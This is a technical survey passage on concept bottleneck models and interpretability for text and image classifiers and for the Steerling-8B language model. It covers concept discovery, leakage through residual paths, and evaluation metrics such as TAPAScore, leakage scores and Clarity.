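For example, a classifier might have to predict a restaurant's rating from the review "The soup came cold, but they replaced it at once." A language model asked to list concepts might propose "food quality" and "attentive staff", which are easy to understand but may not be enough to predict the rating. A search through a model's hidden states might find a direction that is active whenever a complaint turns into praise, a pattern missing from the list. Someone would then have to work out what activates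 that direction before naming it.

### Concept lists for text classifiers

Ludan and colleagues introduced Text Bottleneck Models in 2023. According to Stammer and colleagues, the method repeatedly prompts a language model for new concepts based on examples that the classifier gets wrong. If the restaurant classifier keeps overrating cheap places with bland food, the language model might propose "value for money" based on those reviews.

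This ties the list to the data more closely than prompting with class names does. But a mislabeled review also counts as a mistake, and a language model asked to explain it will still propose something. The method also can't find patterns that the language model can't put into words.

CT-CBM (Bhan et al., 2025) starts with candidate concepts that need no human labels. According to Stammer and colleagues, it scores the candidates by the importance of their activations and keeps adding concepts until a residual branch, a side path for information that the concepts miss, levels off. At that point the remaining candidates probably have little to add, but the set may still lack a concept that was never a candidate.

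CB-LLM (Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a permanent side path. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes CB-LLM as a concept layer with an unsupervised path beside it. Text generation needs such a path more than classification does, because no practical concept list covers all the grammar, spelling and facts that go into choosing the next word.

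The side path can undermine the concepts if it carries the same information. For example, if the concept layer has a score for negative tone and the side path also encodes tone, setting the score to zero may leave the text as negative as before. CB-LLM uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side path. In this technique, a second network is usually trained to detect the concepts in the side path, while the side path is trained to prevent that detection. However, the side path may still contain concept information that one detector misses but another could find. Gao and colleagues describe models with such side channels as trading some fidelity for capability.

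### Concepts learned across several layers

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) learns concepts from the hidden states of a pretrained language model, without a predefined list. It attaches small networks to several of the model's layers, and each network turns the hidden states into a few concept scores. Learned gates filter these scores, and the classifier receives only a summary of the filtered scores from each layer. The hidden states still pass from layer to layer without restriction. After training, a language model generates a name for each concept from the word sequences and examples that activate it.

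Ranjbar and colleagues test whether the classifier relies on these concepts by removing the ones that most support a prediction and comparing the effect with removing the same number at random. They caution that a larger effect shows reliance but does not prove that a concept has a clean meaning. The adapters' accuracy stayed close to that of an unrestricted model on toxicity detection but was somewhat lower on emotion classification. When the task was to fill in a missing verb from the whole vocabulary, an otherwise matching model without concepts ranked the candidates better.

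### AnyBottle on news and medical abstracts

Stammer and colleagues also applied AnyBottle to text. They replaced the image backbone with Gemma, a family of Google language models, and took the pool of concepts from an SAE on its hidden states. The selection procedure stayed the same, but the blind spots were words that influenced the teacher and not the student. One dataset, AG News, has news stories on four topics. The other, PubMed-20k, has sentences from medical abstracts, which the classifier sorts into five roles, such as describing methods or results.

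They tried two kinds of teacher. One is a small network trained on the backbone's hidden states, as in the image experiments. The other is an instruction-tuned language model used zero-shot, meaning without training for the task, and its answer comes from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.

The description score measures how understandable a concept is. One language model describes the concept from the documents that activate it most, and a second model uses only that description to predict how active the concept will be on other documents. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description doesn't help.

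| Dataset and teacher (teacher's accuracy) | Concepts used | Accuracy | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained (90.54%) | 94 selected by AnyBottle | 90.36% | 0.469 |
| | All 31,477 active SAE units | 90.42% | 0.327 |
| AG News, zero-shot (69.68%) | 30 selected by AnyBottle | 70.50% | 0.094 |
| | All 9,710 active SAE units | 88.25% | 0.157 |
| PubMed-20k, trained (76.05%) | 100 selected by AnyBottle | 76.03% | 0.526 |
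| | All 25,893 active SAE units | 73.58% | 0.453 |
| PubMed-20k, zero-shot (27.88%) | 23 selected by AnyBottle | 43.81% | 0.146 |
| | All 7,853 active SAE units | 70.92% | 0.087 |

With a trained teacher, AnyBottle needed about 100 concepts to match the teacher on both datasets, and the selected concepts were easier to describe than the average active unit. With the zero-shot teacher on AG News, the 30 selected concepts had a description score of only 0.094, lower than the average for all active units, so a person reading the descriptions would learn very little about when each concept is active.

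Even before selection, the active units had lower description scores with the zero-shot teacher, at 0.157 on AG News compared with 0.327 with the other teacher. The backbone could explain this, because the two teachers use different ones, but so could the teacher, because AnyBottle fine-tunes the SAE to preserve the teacher's predictions. With the zero-shot teacher, selection lowered the description score on AG News but raised it on PubMed-20k, so selection does not always favour the units that are hardest to describe.

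On PubMed-20k, the zero-shot teacher was only 27.88% accurate, where guessing would give 20%. AnyBottle reached a higher 43.81% because its final classifier trains on the true labels. A classifier on all the active units reached 70.92%, so the hidden states contained much more useful information than AnyBottle selected. AnyBottle looks for concepts that explain the teacher and can stop once the student is about as accurate as the teacher, so a poor teacher can end the search early.

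### The additive concept module in Steerling-8B

In text generation, the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs with a bottleneck built for this task. The model has about 33,000 labelled concepts and about 100,000 that it discovers during training.

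Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order, before moving to the next block, whereas autoregressive models write one token after another. Madsen and colleagues also put the concept module into autoregressive models, but only in smaller training runs that measured how loss and interpretability change with scale. The discovered concepts and steering results below all come from the diffusion model.

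The last step of an ordinary language model is a linear classifier. For each token $y$ in the vocabulary, it computes the raw score $\ell_y=h\cdot W_y$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $W_y$ holds the output layer's weights for that token. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts,

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_jU_j .$$

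Here $k_i$ is the score of known concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its direction, while $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the score and direction of discovered concept $j$. Two small networks compute the scores from $h$, and a sigmoid keeps each score between 0 and 1. The residual $\varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$ is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the raw score of every token splits in the same way,

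$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y ,$$

and known concept $i$ contributes exactly $k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y$.

The known concepts come from a written list made by an automatic pipeline called Atlas. It tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into the 33,000 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages with them. Madsen and colleagues showed people the words typical of a concept and asked them to rate how well different names fitted those words. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for wrong but similar names. Atlas's names fit the words well, but the study did not test whether the directions in Steerling-8B match the names.

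The exact split is weaker evidence that the concepts are meaningful than it may seem. Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts add up to $h$ whatever $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ are. Replacing $\hat k$ with an arbitrary direction labeled "pizza" would leave the predictions unchanged, because the residual would make up the difference. Whether the concepts mean anything depends on how training shapes them.

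### Keeping the three parts distinct

The training objective adds up four losses,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{indep}} .$$

The first is the usual language modelling loss, which penalises wrong predictions for the masked tokens. The second trains the known scores to match the Atlas labels. These labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the model combines its scores for the masked tokens $t$ of the passage,

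$$k_i^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{i,t}) .$$

If a concept scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0 on three masked tokens, its score for the passage is $1-0.5\times0.8\times1=0.6$. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between these passage scores and the labels. When a passage is labeled as containing a concept, one high score at any masked token is enough to make the loss for that concept low, so the concept doesn't have to be active at the words that express it.

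The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what the labelled concepts leave out,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\frac1{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal M}\bigl\lVert \hat u_t-(h_t-\hat k_t^{\text{true}})\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of masked tokens and $\hat k^{\text{true}}$ uses the Atlas labels in place of the predicted scores. If the match were perfect and the predicted scores agreed with the labels, there would be no residual.

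The independence loss penalises overlap between the known and discovered parts,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}=\frac{\lVert\Psi^{\top}\Phi\rVert_F^2}{d^2(|\mathcal M|-1)} .$$

The rows of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are the vectors $\hat k_t$ and $\hat u_t$, respectively, with their averages subtracted, and $d$ is the length of a hidden state. The loss is zero when no entry of one part has a linear relationship with any entry of the other, but nonlinear relationships can remain. For example, if an entry of $\hat k$ takes the values $-1$, 0 and 1 equally often and an entry of $\hat u$ is its square, the two have zero covariance even though the first determines the second.

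Residual dropout sometimes removes $\varepsilon$ during training, so the model cannot rely on it. Teacher forcing sometimes replaces the predicted $\hat k$ with the version based on the Atlas labels. Madsen and colleagues introduced it partly to prevent leakage, since the replacement makes it harder for the concept scores to carry extra information. They phased it out in a second stage of training because the finished model has no labels to use, and from then on the language modelling loss could again push extra information into the scores. The second stage also limits each prediction to the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring discovered ones, so the explanation for a single token can include up to 160 concepts plus the residual.

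The known and discovered parts were difficult to keep distinct. The independence loss rose sharply in the final third of the main training run, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavier masking and less teacher forcing. The second stage used a penalty that also covered the residual, and lowered the loss from 1.91 to 1.55. After training to follow instructions, the loss was 2.86, so the known and discovered parts overlap most in the version that users would chat with.

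### Naming a concept from the words it promotes

The discovered concepts have no labels, so Guide Labs identifies them by their effect on the vocabulary. The product $WU_j$ gives one number for each token, which is how strongly concept $j$ raises or lowers that token's raw score. If the tokens with the highest numbers share a theme, that theme becomes the concept's name. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages, for numbers written as words, and for broken Unicode characters.

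This method takes little compute and needs no example texts. It resembles DN-CBM's nearest-word rule, but the link between direction and word is better supported here because Steerling-8B makes its predictions with the same multiplication. However, the top tokens show only which words a concept promotes, not what activates it. A concept that promotes "colour" and "favour" might be active in any text with British spelling, or only in texts about Britain. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at texts where the concept's score is high.

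Guide Labs compared known and discovered concepts on a coherence score computed from the model's representations. Most known concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and most discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model also rated both kinds at about 7 to 8 out of 10 for crispness, based on each concept's top tokens and label. These ratings suggest that many discovered concepts promote related words, but they don't test whether a concept's name predicts when the concept is active. The description scores that Stammer and colleagues used for AnyBottle would test this.

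The losses also do little to make individual discovered concepts meaningful. Every loss depends on the discovered concepts only through their sum $\hat u$, so two different sets of concepts with the same sum get the same loss. The limits on the scores and on the number of active concepts rule out some sets but don't determine a unique one. Guide Labs criticises SAEs because a model's activations can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, with nothing to show which is right. Much the same objection applies to Steerling-8B's discovered concepts, and a second training run might find different ones.

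The directions also overlap heavily. To save memory, Steerling-8B builds all the discovered directions from the same 256 vectors, which are the rows of $B$ in the product $U=AB$. About 100,000 directions therefore lie in a space of at most 256 dimensions, so they cannot all be linearly independent, and many combinations of scores can produce the same $\hat u$. This weakens Madsen and colleagues' argument that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned vector.

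### What the residual carries

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a prediction that passes through concepts as

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|} .$$

The average was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after the second stage and 0.893 after instruction training. The residual thus accounts for roughly 11% to 15% of the total, which can still be enough to decide a prediction:

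| Next token | Known concepts | Discovered concepts | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beak" | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| "crest" | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 7 |

In this made-up example, concepts account for 7/8, or 0.875, of the score for "beak", close to Steerling-8B's average. Without the residual, however, the model would choose "crest", which would score 7.5 to 7 for "beak". An explanation that listed only the concepts would therefore omit the residual, which decided the choice.

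The measure also counts known and discovered concepts together, so a high value can come mostly from discovered concepts whose names nobody has checked against real texts. It sums the contributions within each part before taking the absolute value, so large positive and negative contributions can cancel. The number of contributing concepts (NCC), which De Santis and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, avoids this cancellation by taking the absolute value of each concept's contribution.

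Training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without any residual raised the concept share to 1 by definition but hurt the model's language ability. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing would give 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The residual evidently carries information that the concepts could not replace at this size, and Madsen and colleagues kept it. The residual is needed partly because a restricted set of concept directions leaves more for it to represent. In another test, building the discovered directions from 256 shared vectors lowered the concept share from about 0.90 to 0.80.

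### Do the labels match causal effects?

A forum post about the first release, *Steerling-8B*, objects to training a model's concept scores to match labels, comparing this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools used to inspect it. Such a model could learn to produce the expected scores while making its decisions in some other way. The labelled concepts would look convincing but have no causal effect.

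The formulas partly resolve this objection for the last step of the computation. Lowering a concept's score from 0.8 to 0 changes the raw score of token $y$ by exactly $-0.8\,K_i\cdot W_y$ if the other parts, including the residual $\varepsilon$, stay fixed. But if the model recalculates the residual after the change, $\varepsilon$ offsets the difference and the prediction stays the same.

The formulas also describe only the last step. By the time the module receives $h$, the earlier layers may already have determined the next word, and a concept score may only reflect that result. Madsen and colleagues accordingly guarantee only particular kinds of attribution and do not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model", but one with an inspectable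 interface built into its computation.

Steering gives more direct evidence because it tests how changing a concept affects the generated text. Madsen and colleagues added a known concept's direction to the hidden states in the later layers, for each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model then rated each text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on how well written it was. The last column of the table is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low.

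| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After second stage, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering raised the concept rating from almost zero to above 1, so the directions clearly have some of the effects their names suggest. Naming the concept in the prompt instead gave a lower concept rating but much better writing. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added those concepts' directions. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had never encountered such additions during training. This failure is possible because the network that detects a concept is separate from the direction the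 concept adds to the output.

Steerling-8B's developers therefore trained it to respond to steering. One new loss trains the detector to detect an added concept, and another trains the output layer to produce words typical of that concept. In a shorter comparison, this training raised the concept rating only from 1.208 to 1.244, while quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139. The model's response to an added direction is useful for controlling text, but because the model was trained to respond this way, the response is weaker evidence that it relies on the concept without steering.

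Steering also doesn't rule out leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Adding its direction could produce text about sports, and the calculated contribution could be exactly right, but the label would still describe only part of what the concept does.

Their other measures give little evidence about this. The average concept loss was 0.002, but a low loss is easy to reach because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage had seven labels on average, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. For the alignment measure, a language model compares a known concept's name with the tokens that concept promotes. The average score was 3.77 out of 5 after the second stage. This score depends only on the promoted tokens, so a "sports" concept that also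 encodes gender could still do well.

Guide Labs produced all of these measurements itself, and the forum post argues against the design without testing the model. But the company has released the model and its attribution and steering tools, so outside researchers can run their own tests. Like Ranjbar and colleagues, they could compare the effect of removing the known concepts that contribute most to a prediction with the effect of removing the same number at random, while holding the residual fixed. They could also train a small model with shuffled Atlas labels as a control, much as De Santis and colleagues used random words. If its concept share were still close to 0.88, that figure would be little evidence that the labels are right, because the discovered concepts can make up for whatever the known ones fail to represent.

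## Measuring the interpretability of discovered concepts

Suppose a model labels a photograph "Lisbon" and its explanation lists a concept named "bridge" as the main reason. Anyone who wants to rely on this explanation needs to know whether the images that activate the concept have anything in common and, if so, whether "bridge" is the right word for it. They also need to know whether the concept's score rises when a bridge is in the picture and falls when it isn't, even in images not used to choose the name. Finally, they need to know whether the explanation helps a person, for example to notice that a prediction is wrong.

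A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the others. The images that activate a concept may all show a river, for example, while the concept's name is wrong. Even if the name and the score are both right, the explanation can be useless to someone who has to read fifty such scores at once.

### Do the images have something in common?

The usual test is to show people the images that activate a concept most strongly. Rao and colleagues did this for DN-CBM's SAE units, using images from ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. They asked people whether the images share something recognisable and, if so, how accurate the unit's name is. For comparison, people also rated single features of CLIP's image embedding, named with CLIP-Dissect. The SAE units were clearly more consistent than the single features.

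The study sampled units whose names were close to their directions in CLIP's space, far from them, or in between. In both groups, consistency fell as the distance grew, so a unit that matches no word in the vocabulary well may itself be incoherent. The sampling also makes the study more representative than the paper's example images, such as those for "asleep", which all come from units with closely matching names.

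A task with a right answer is a stricter test than a rating scale, which lets people be generous because almost any set of photographs seems to have a theme if one looks for it. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind M-CBM, used such tasks to compare BotCL with their own model, LCBM. Both models learn their concepts without a word list. The 72 participants, mostly in their twenties, each answered 18 questions, half about each model.

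Participants answered three types of questions. In the intruder task, they saw five images and had to find the one that did not belong to the concept. In the completion task, they saw four images of a concept and had to choose another from a set of options. The wrong options came from the model's other concepts. In the naming task, they described a set of images in one or two words or wrote "no pattern".

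LCBM's largest leads over BotCL were 25 percentage points on the intruder task and 64 on the completion task. A reliable comparison needs many concepts as well as many participants, but if the 18 questions were split evenly, each participant answered only three of each type for each model.

The tasks also do not specify what the shared feature is. In one sample intruder question, the odd image is the only one showing a bird and also the only one showing an animal with a black coat, so two participants could answer correctly with different concepts in mind.

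### Automatic consistency scores

A computer can replace the participants by measuring how similar the images are. The monosemanticity score does this for one unit at a time by averaging the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. BotCL's consistency loss rewards much the same thing during training, so a high score for BotCL would partly show that its training had worked.

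*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* tested the monosemanticity score on controls that should score poorly. One control was an untrained SAE with random weights, and another consisted of random activations. Their average scores were about the same as those of trained SAEs, both on photographs of birds and on everyday scenes. A second measure, of whether images close together in the backbone's space remain close in the SAE's, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

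The study acknowledges that the monosemanticity score describes single units and that averaging it over a whole SAE goes beyond its original purpose. The score may still be useful for comparing two units in the same dictionary, but a high average doesn't show that an SAE has learned anything.

### A consistent concept with the wrong name

A concept can be consistent but still hard to name accurately. LCBM used 15 concepts for CIFAR-10, and the seven images that most strongly activate concept 8 show animals on light backgrounds. Because these images have an obvious theme, the concept should do well in an intruder or completion task. Someone naming it from these images might reasonably choose "animal", even though they also share light backgrounds.

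But LCBM also used concept 8 to classify a photograph of a truck with no animal in it, and a heat map for the concept highlights the pale sky. The concept's strongest examples all showed animals on light backgrounds, but the concept seems to respond only to the backgrounds. The name "animal on a light background" wouldn't fit the truck either.

The naming task in De Santis and colleagues' study would probably miss this mistake. It uses a sentence encoder to measure how similar participants' answers are to one another, and LCBM's concepts score up to 0.35 higher than BotCL's. If everyone who saw the seven animals wrote "animal", they would agree perfectly but still be wrong. Unless the researchers excluded answers of "no pattern", these could also inflate the score, because two people who both write it agree completely.

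Testing a concept's name requires images that were not used to choose it. Description-based scores, like the one for AnyBottle's text concepts, do this by using a description to predict a unit's activity on other inputs and correlating the predictions with its actual activity.

The result depends on which inputs the test includes. Suppose a unit fires only for suspension bridges and its description is "bridge". The test set has two photographs each of suspension bridges, arch bridges and forests:

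| Photographs | Actual activity | Predicted from "bridge" | Predicted from "suspension bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension bridges | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Arch bridges | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Forests | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The correlation is 0.5 for "bridge" and 1 for "suspension bridge". Without the arch bridges, both descriptions would score 1, and the test would not show that "bridge" is too broad. A random sample of photographs contains few arch bridges, so a useful test has to deliberately include near misses, as M-CBM does when naming a concept.

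### Matching units to human labels

When a dataset already has concept labels, one can check whether any unit behaves like a labelled concept without naming the unit. De Santis and colleagues paired LCBM's concepts one-to-one with the labels to make the pairs agree as well as possible. They measured agreement by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of images activating the concept that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled images that activate the concept. On the bird images, LCBM scored 0.55, compared with 0.45 for Label-free CBM and at most 0.37 for BotCL. On a task with handwritten digits, LCBM scored 0.88 because its ten concepts were the ten digits.

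One-to-one pairing underrates an SAE that has split a concept across several units. Suppose ten photographs show a striped belly. Unit A fires for five of them and nothing else, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67. Unit B fires for four of the others and one photograph without a striped belly. Together, the two units cover nine of the ten with one false positive, for an F1 of 0.9.

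*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses a procedure that can match one label to several units. It picks the unit that best matches the label, removes the photographs that this unit accounts for, and looks for the unit that best matches the rest. It stops after three units in the main experiments, or earlier if adding a unit doesn't raise F1. This procedure gave higher scores than one-to-one pairing for all four types of SAE in the study.

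More units also mean more chances of a lucky match, so even an untrained SAE scores higher when it is larger. The study therefore subtracts the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's. After this correction, the SAEs scored far below simple classifiers trained on the same embeddings with the human labels. The backbone's embeddings thus contain much more information about the labelled attributes than the SAE's units capture.

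### Changing one attribute at a time

A unit can match a label without responding to the labelled property. If most of the birds with striped bellies in a dataset belong to two species, units that recognise those species will match the label "striped belly" well. To find out whether a unit responds to the stripes themselves, one has to change the belly pattern while keeping the rest of the bird the same.

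The same study used an image generator to create image pairs for this purpose. For the birds, the generator changed one attribute in a photograph, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and kept the bird's identity, pose and background the same. These edits covered 45 attributes. For everyday scenes, the generator removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella. A classifier checked whether each edit had worked, and people then removed the failures.

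The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures how the matched units react. Let $m_a(x)$ be 1 if at least one of the units matched to attribute $a$ fires for image $x$, and 0 otherwise. If an edit turns $x$ into $\hat x$ by replacing attribute $r$ with attribute $a$, the two responses are

$$\delta_{\text{add}}=m_a(\hat x)-m_a(x),\qquad \delta_{\text{rem}}=m_r(\hat x)-m_r(x).$$

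The first should be 1 and the second $-1$. Averaging each over all pairs gives

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

For example, take 100 pairs in which a solid breast becomes spotted. The "spotted" units switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}=0.35$. The "solid" units switch off in 30 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}=-0.20$. The TAPAScore is 0.55 out of a possible 2. For the scenes, where the edits only remove objects, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0 and the maximum is 1.

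TAPAScore was close to zero for the untrained SAE and for random activations, and clearly higher for trained SAEs, so it passes the test that the monosemanticity score failed. Units matched to attributes that the edit did not change also stayed stable, which suggests that the units were not just responding to traces of the editing.

Matching and TAPAScore sometimes give conflicting results. The study tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 units. With SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest scores, matching on the birds improved up to 2,048 units, but TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had more units that correlated with an attribute without responding to it. On the everyday scenes, TAPAScore also declined in the largest dictionaries for most types of SAE. The study recommends moderate sizes. DN-CBM's 8,192 units and the 65,536 that Kulkarni and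 colleagues examined both exceed the tested range, although those SAEs were also trained on much larger image collections.

TAPAScore counts only whether a unit fires, so even a large change in activity can leave it unchanged. In Schrodi and colleagues' chainsaw test, for example, removing the blade halved the matching concept's score. That is good evidence that the concept detects blades, but it would add nothing to a TAPAScore because the concept's score stayed above zero.

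TAPAScore also doesn't test the names that a CBM shows its users. It selects units by matching them to human labels, so a unit could respond perfectly to spotted breasts while an automatic naming method calls it "thrush". The same image pairs could test such names if units were selected by name instead.

### Comparing machine labels with expert labels

In many CBMs, a pretrained model replaces human annotators. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured what is lost through this substitution. They gave every model the same human-written list of concepts, so any difference had to come from the scores and not from the choice of words. They therefore left out DN-CBM, which cannot use a list chosen in advance.

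The evaluation used three datasets. The first contains computer-generated pictures of coloured objects, and the task is to spot a red pill. The second contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "wearing hat" and the person's recorded gender as the label. The third is the bird dataset with 112 attributes. A standard CBM trained on the human labels served as the reference.

The quality of the machine labels varied widely. On the birds, the object detector GroundingDINO had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, whereas CLIP had 53% and 58%. No model did well on the coloured objects, where CLIP had about 32% precision and 30% recall, although its training data surely included colours and simple shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures are too unlike the models' training images.

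GroundingDINO's result on the birds may be inflated. The usual 112 bird attributes are identical for all photographs of a species, so if the experiment kept the original VLG-CBM's class-conditioned annotation, the class labels alone would have ruled out most possible mistakes.

The table shows what three of the models learned. Label F1 measures how well a model predicts the final label. Concept accuracy is an area under a curve, averaged over all concepts, where 1 is perfect.

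| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept accuracy | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Celebrities | CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
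| Birds | CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Label-free CBM predicted the labels about as well as the reference on all three datasets, and slightly better on the celebrity dataset, although its concepts were far less accurate. A user who saw only the label accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the scores for the named concepts were poor.

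The low concept accuracies look more like areas under a precision–recall curve than areas under the ROC curve, which is how Debole and colleagues describe them. Guessing gives an ROC area of 0.5, so a value of 0.25 would mean that scores tend to be higher when a concept is absent, which is unlikely for so many concepts. For a precision–recall curve, guessing gives the share of images that have the concept, so 0.25 should not be read as worse than chance. The ranking of the models is still informative.

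Label-free CBM's errors seem to come from CLIP. CLIP's similarities scored 0.30, 0.38 and 0.25 on the three datasets, almost the same as the concept layer trained to imitate them. VLG-CBM's concept layer scored lower than the GroundingDINO labels it was trained on, with 0.79 compared with 0.98 on the birds and 0.24 compared with 0.56 on the coloured objects. Better machine labels would therefore help, but a concept layer won't necessarily learn them.

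### Accurate concepts can still leak

The leakage column compares predicted concepts with true ones. The procedure orders the $k$ concepts from least to most correlated with the label. For each $\ell$, it trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the predicted values. The difference between their F1 scores is $\text{gap}_\ell$, and

$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,0),$$

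where $Z$ is 1 minus the average F1 score with the true values. Suppose the true values of one, two and three concepts give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the predicted values give 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The positive gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, their average over the three steps is 0.1, $Z$ is 0.4 and LEAK is 0.25. The predicted concepts carry information about the label that the real ones lack.

By this measure, even human labels don't prevent leakage. The reference CBM scored 0.41 on the celebrities, mostly because of a few concepts such as "big lips" and "bald". On the birds, Label-free CBM's leakage was only 0.01, although its concepts were inaccurate. This low score is weak evidence that the concepts are clean. If all photographs of a species share the same true attributes, those attributes almost identify the species, and noisy predictions can hardly identify it better. Debole and colleagues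 also warn that a model with poor label accuracy will tend to show little leakage.

The journal version, by Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), adds correlations over 75 trained models. Concept accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, a measure of how much the learned concepts predict one another in ways the true ones do not. These correlations fit poorly with the claim, still in the abstract, that concept accuracy and quality are "not strongly correlated". The claim is easier to defend for leakage, which showed no clear relationship with the accuracy of the machine labels.

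Leakage rose with label performance, with a correlation of 0.64 overall and 0.97 on the bird dataset. However, the 75 models came from running five methods five times on each of three datasets, and the runs of one method on one dataset gave nearly identical results. There are therefore closer to 15 independent cases than 75, so the correlations' tiny p-values overstate the evidence.

### Combining accuracy, sparsity and precision

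Many papers report how often a model correctly predicts whether a concept is present. This accuracy is misleading when most concepts are absent. A typical photograph in the bird dataset has about 32 of the 312 attributes. A model that marks every attribute as absent is correct on the other 280, or about 90%, but it never identifies an attribute that is present, so its explanations contain no concepts.

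Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a score that such a model would fail. It combines three quantities. Accuracy $A$ is the share of images with the correct label. Sparsity $S$ is the average share of concepts that are inactive. Precision $P$ is the average share of active concepts that are present according to the human labels, and an image with no active concepts counts as 0. Clarity is their harmonic mean,

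$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\frac1S+\frac1P+\frac1A}.$$

Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, accuracy and precision, so one low value reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. With a sparsity of 0.95, an accuracy of 0.80 and a precision of 0.15, the ordinary average is 0.63 but Clarity is only 0.33. Panousis and Marcos chose the harmonic mean because they think high accuracy cannot make up for explanations that name the wrong concepts.

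The tested CBMs use the 312 bird attributes as concepts. Their concept scores come from either CLIP or a predictor trained on human labels. A learned gate, similar to the one in UCBM, selects the active attributes for each image. The table lists the best result for each model. The number of active attributes follows from the sparsity.

| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Active attributes | Precision | Clarity |
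|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, gate based on probabilities | 77.5% | 11 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Human labels, no learned gate | 61.7% | 20 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| CLIP, gate based on probabilities | 76.4% | 14 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, gate that penalises the number of active concepts | 83.2% | 51 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 12 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
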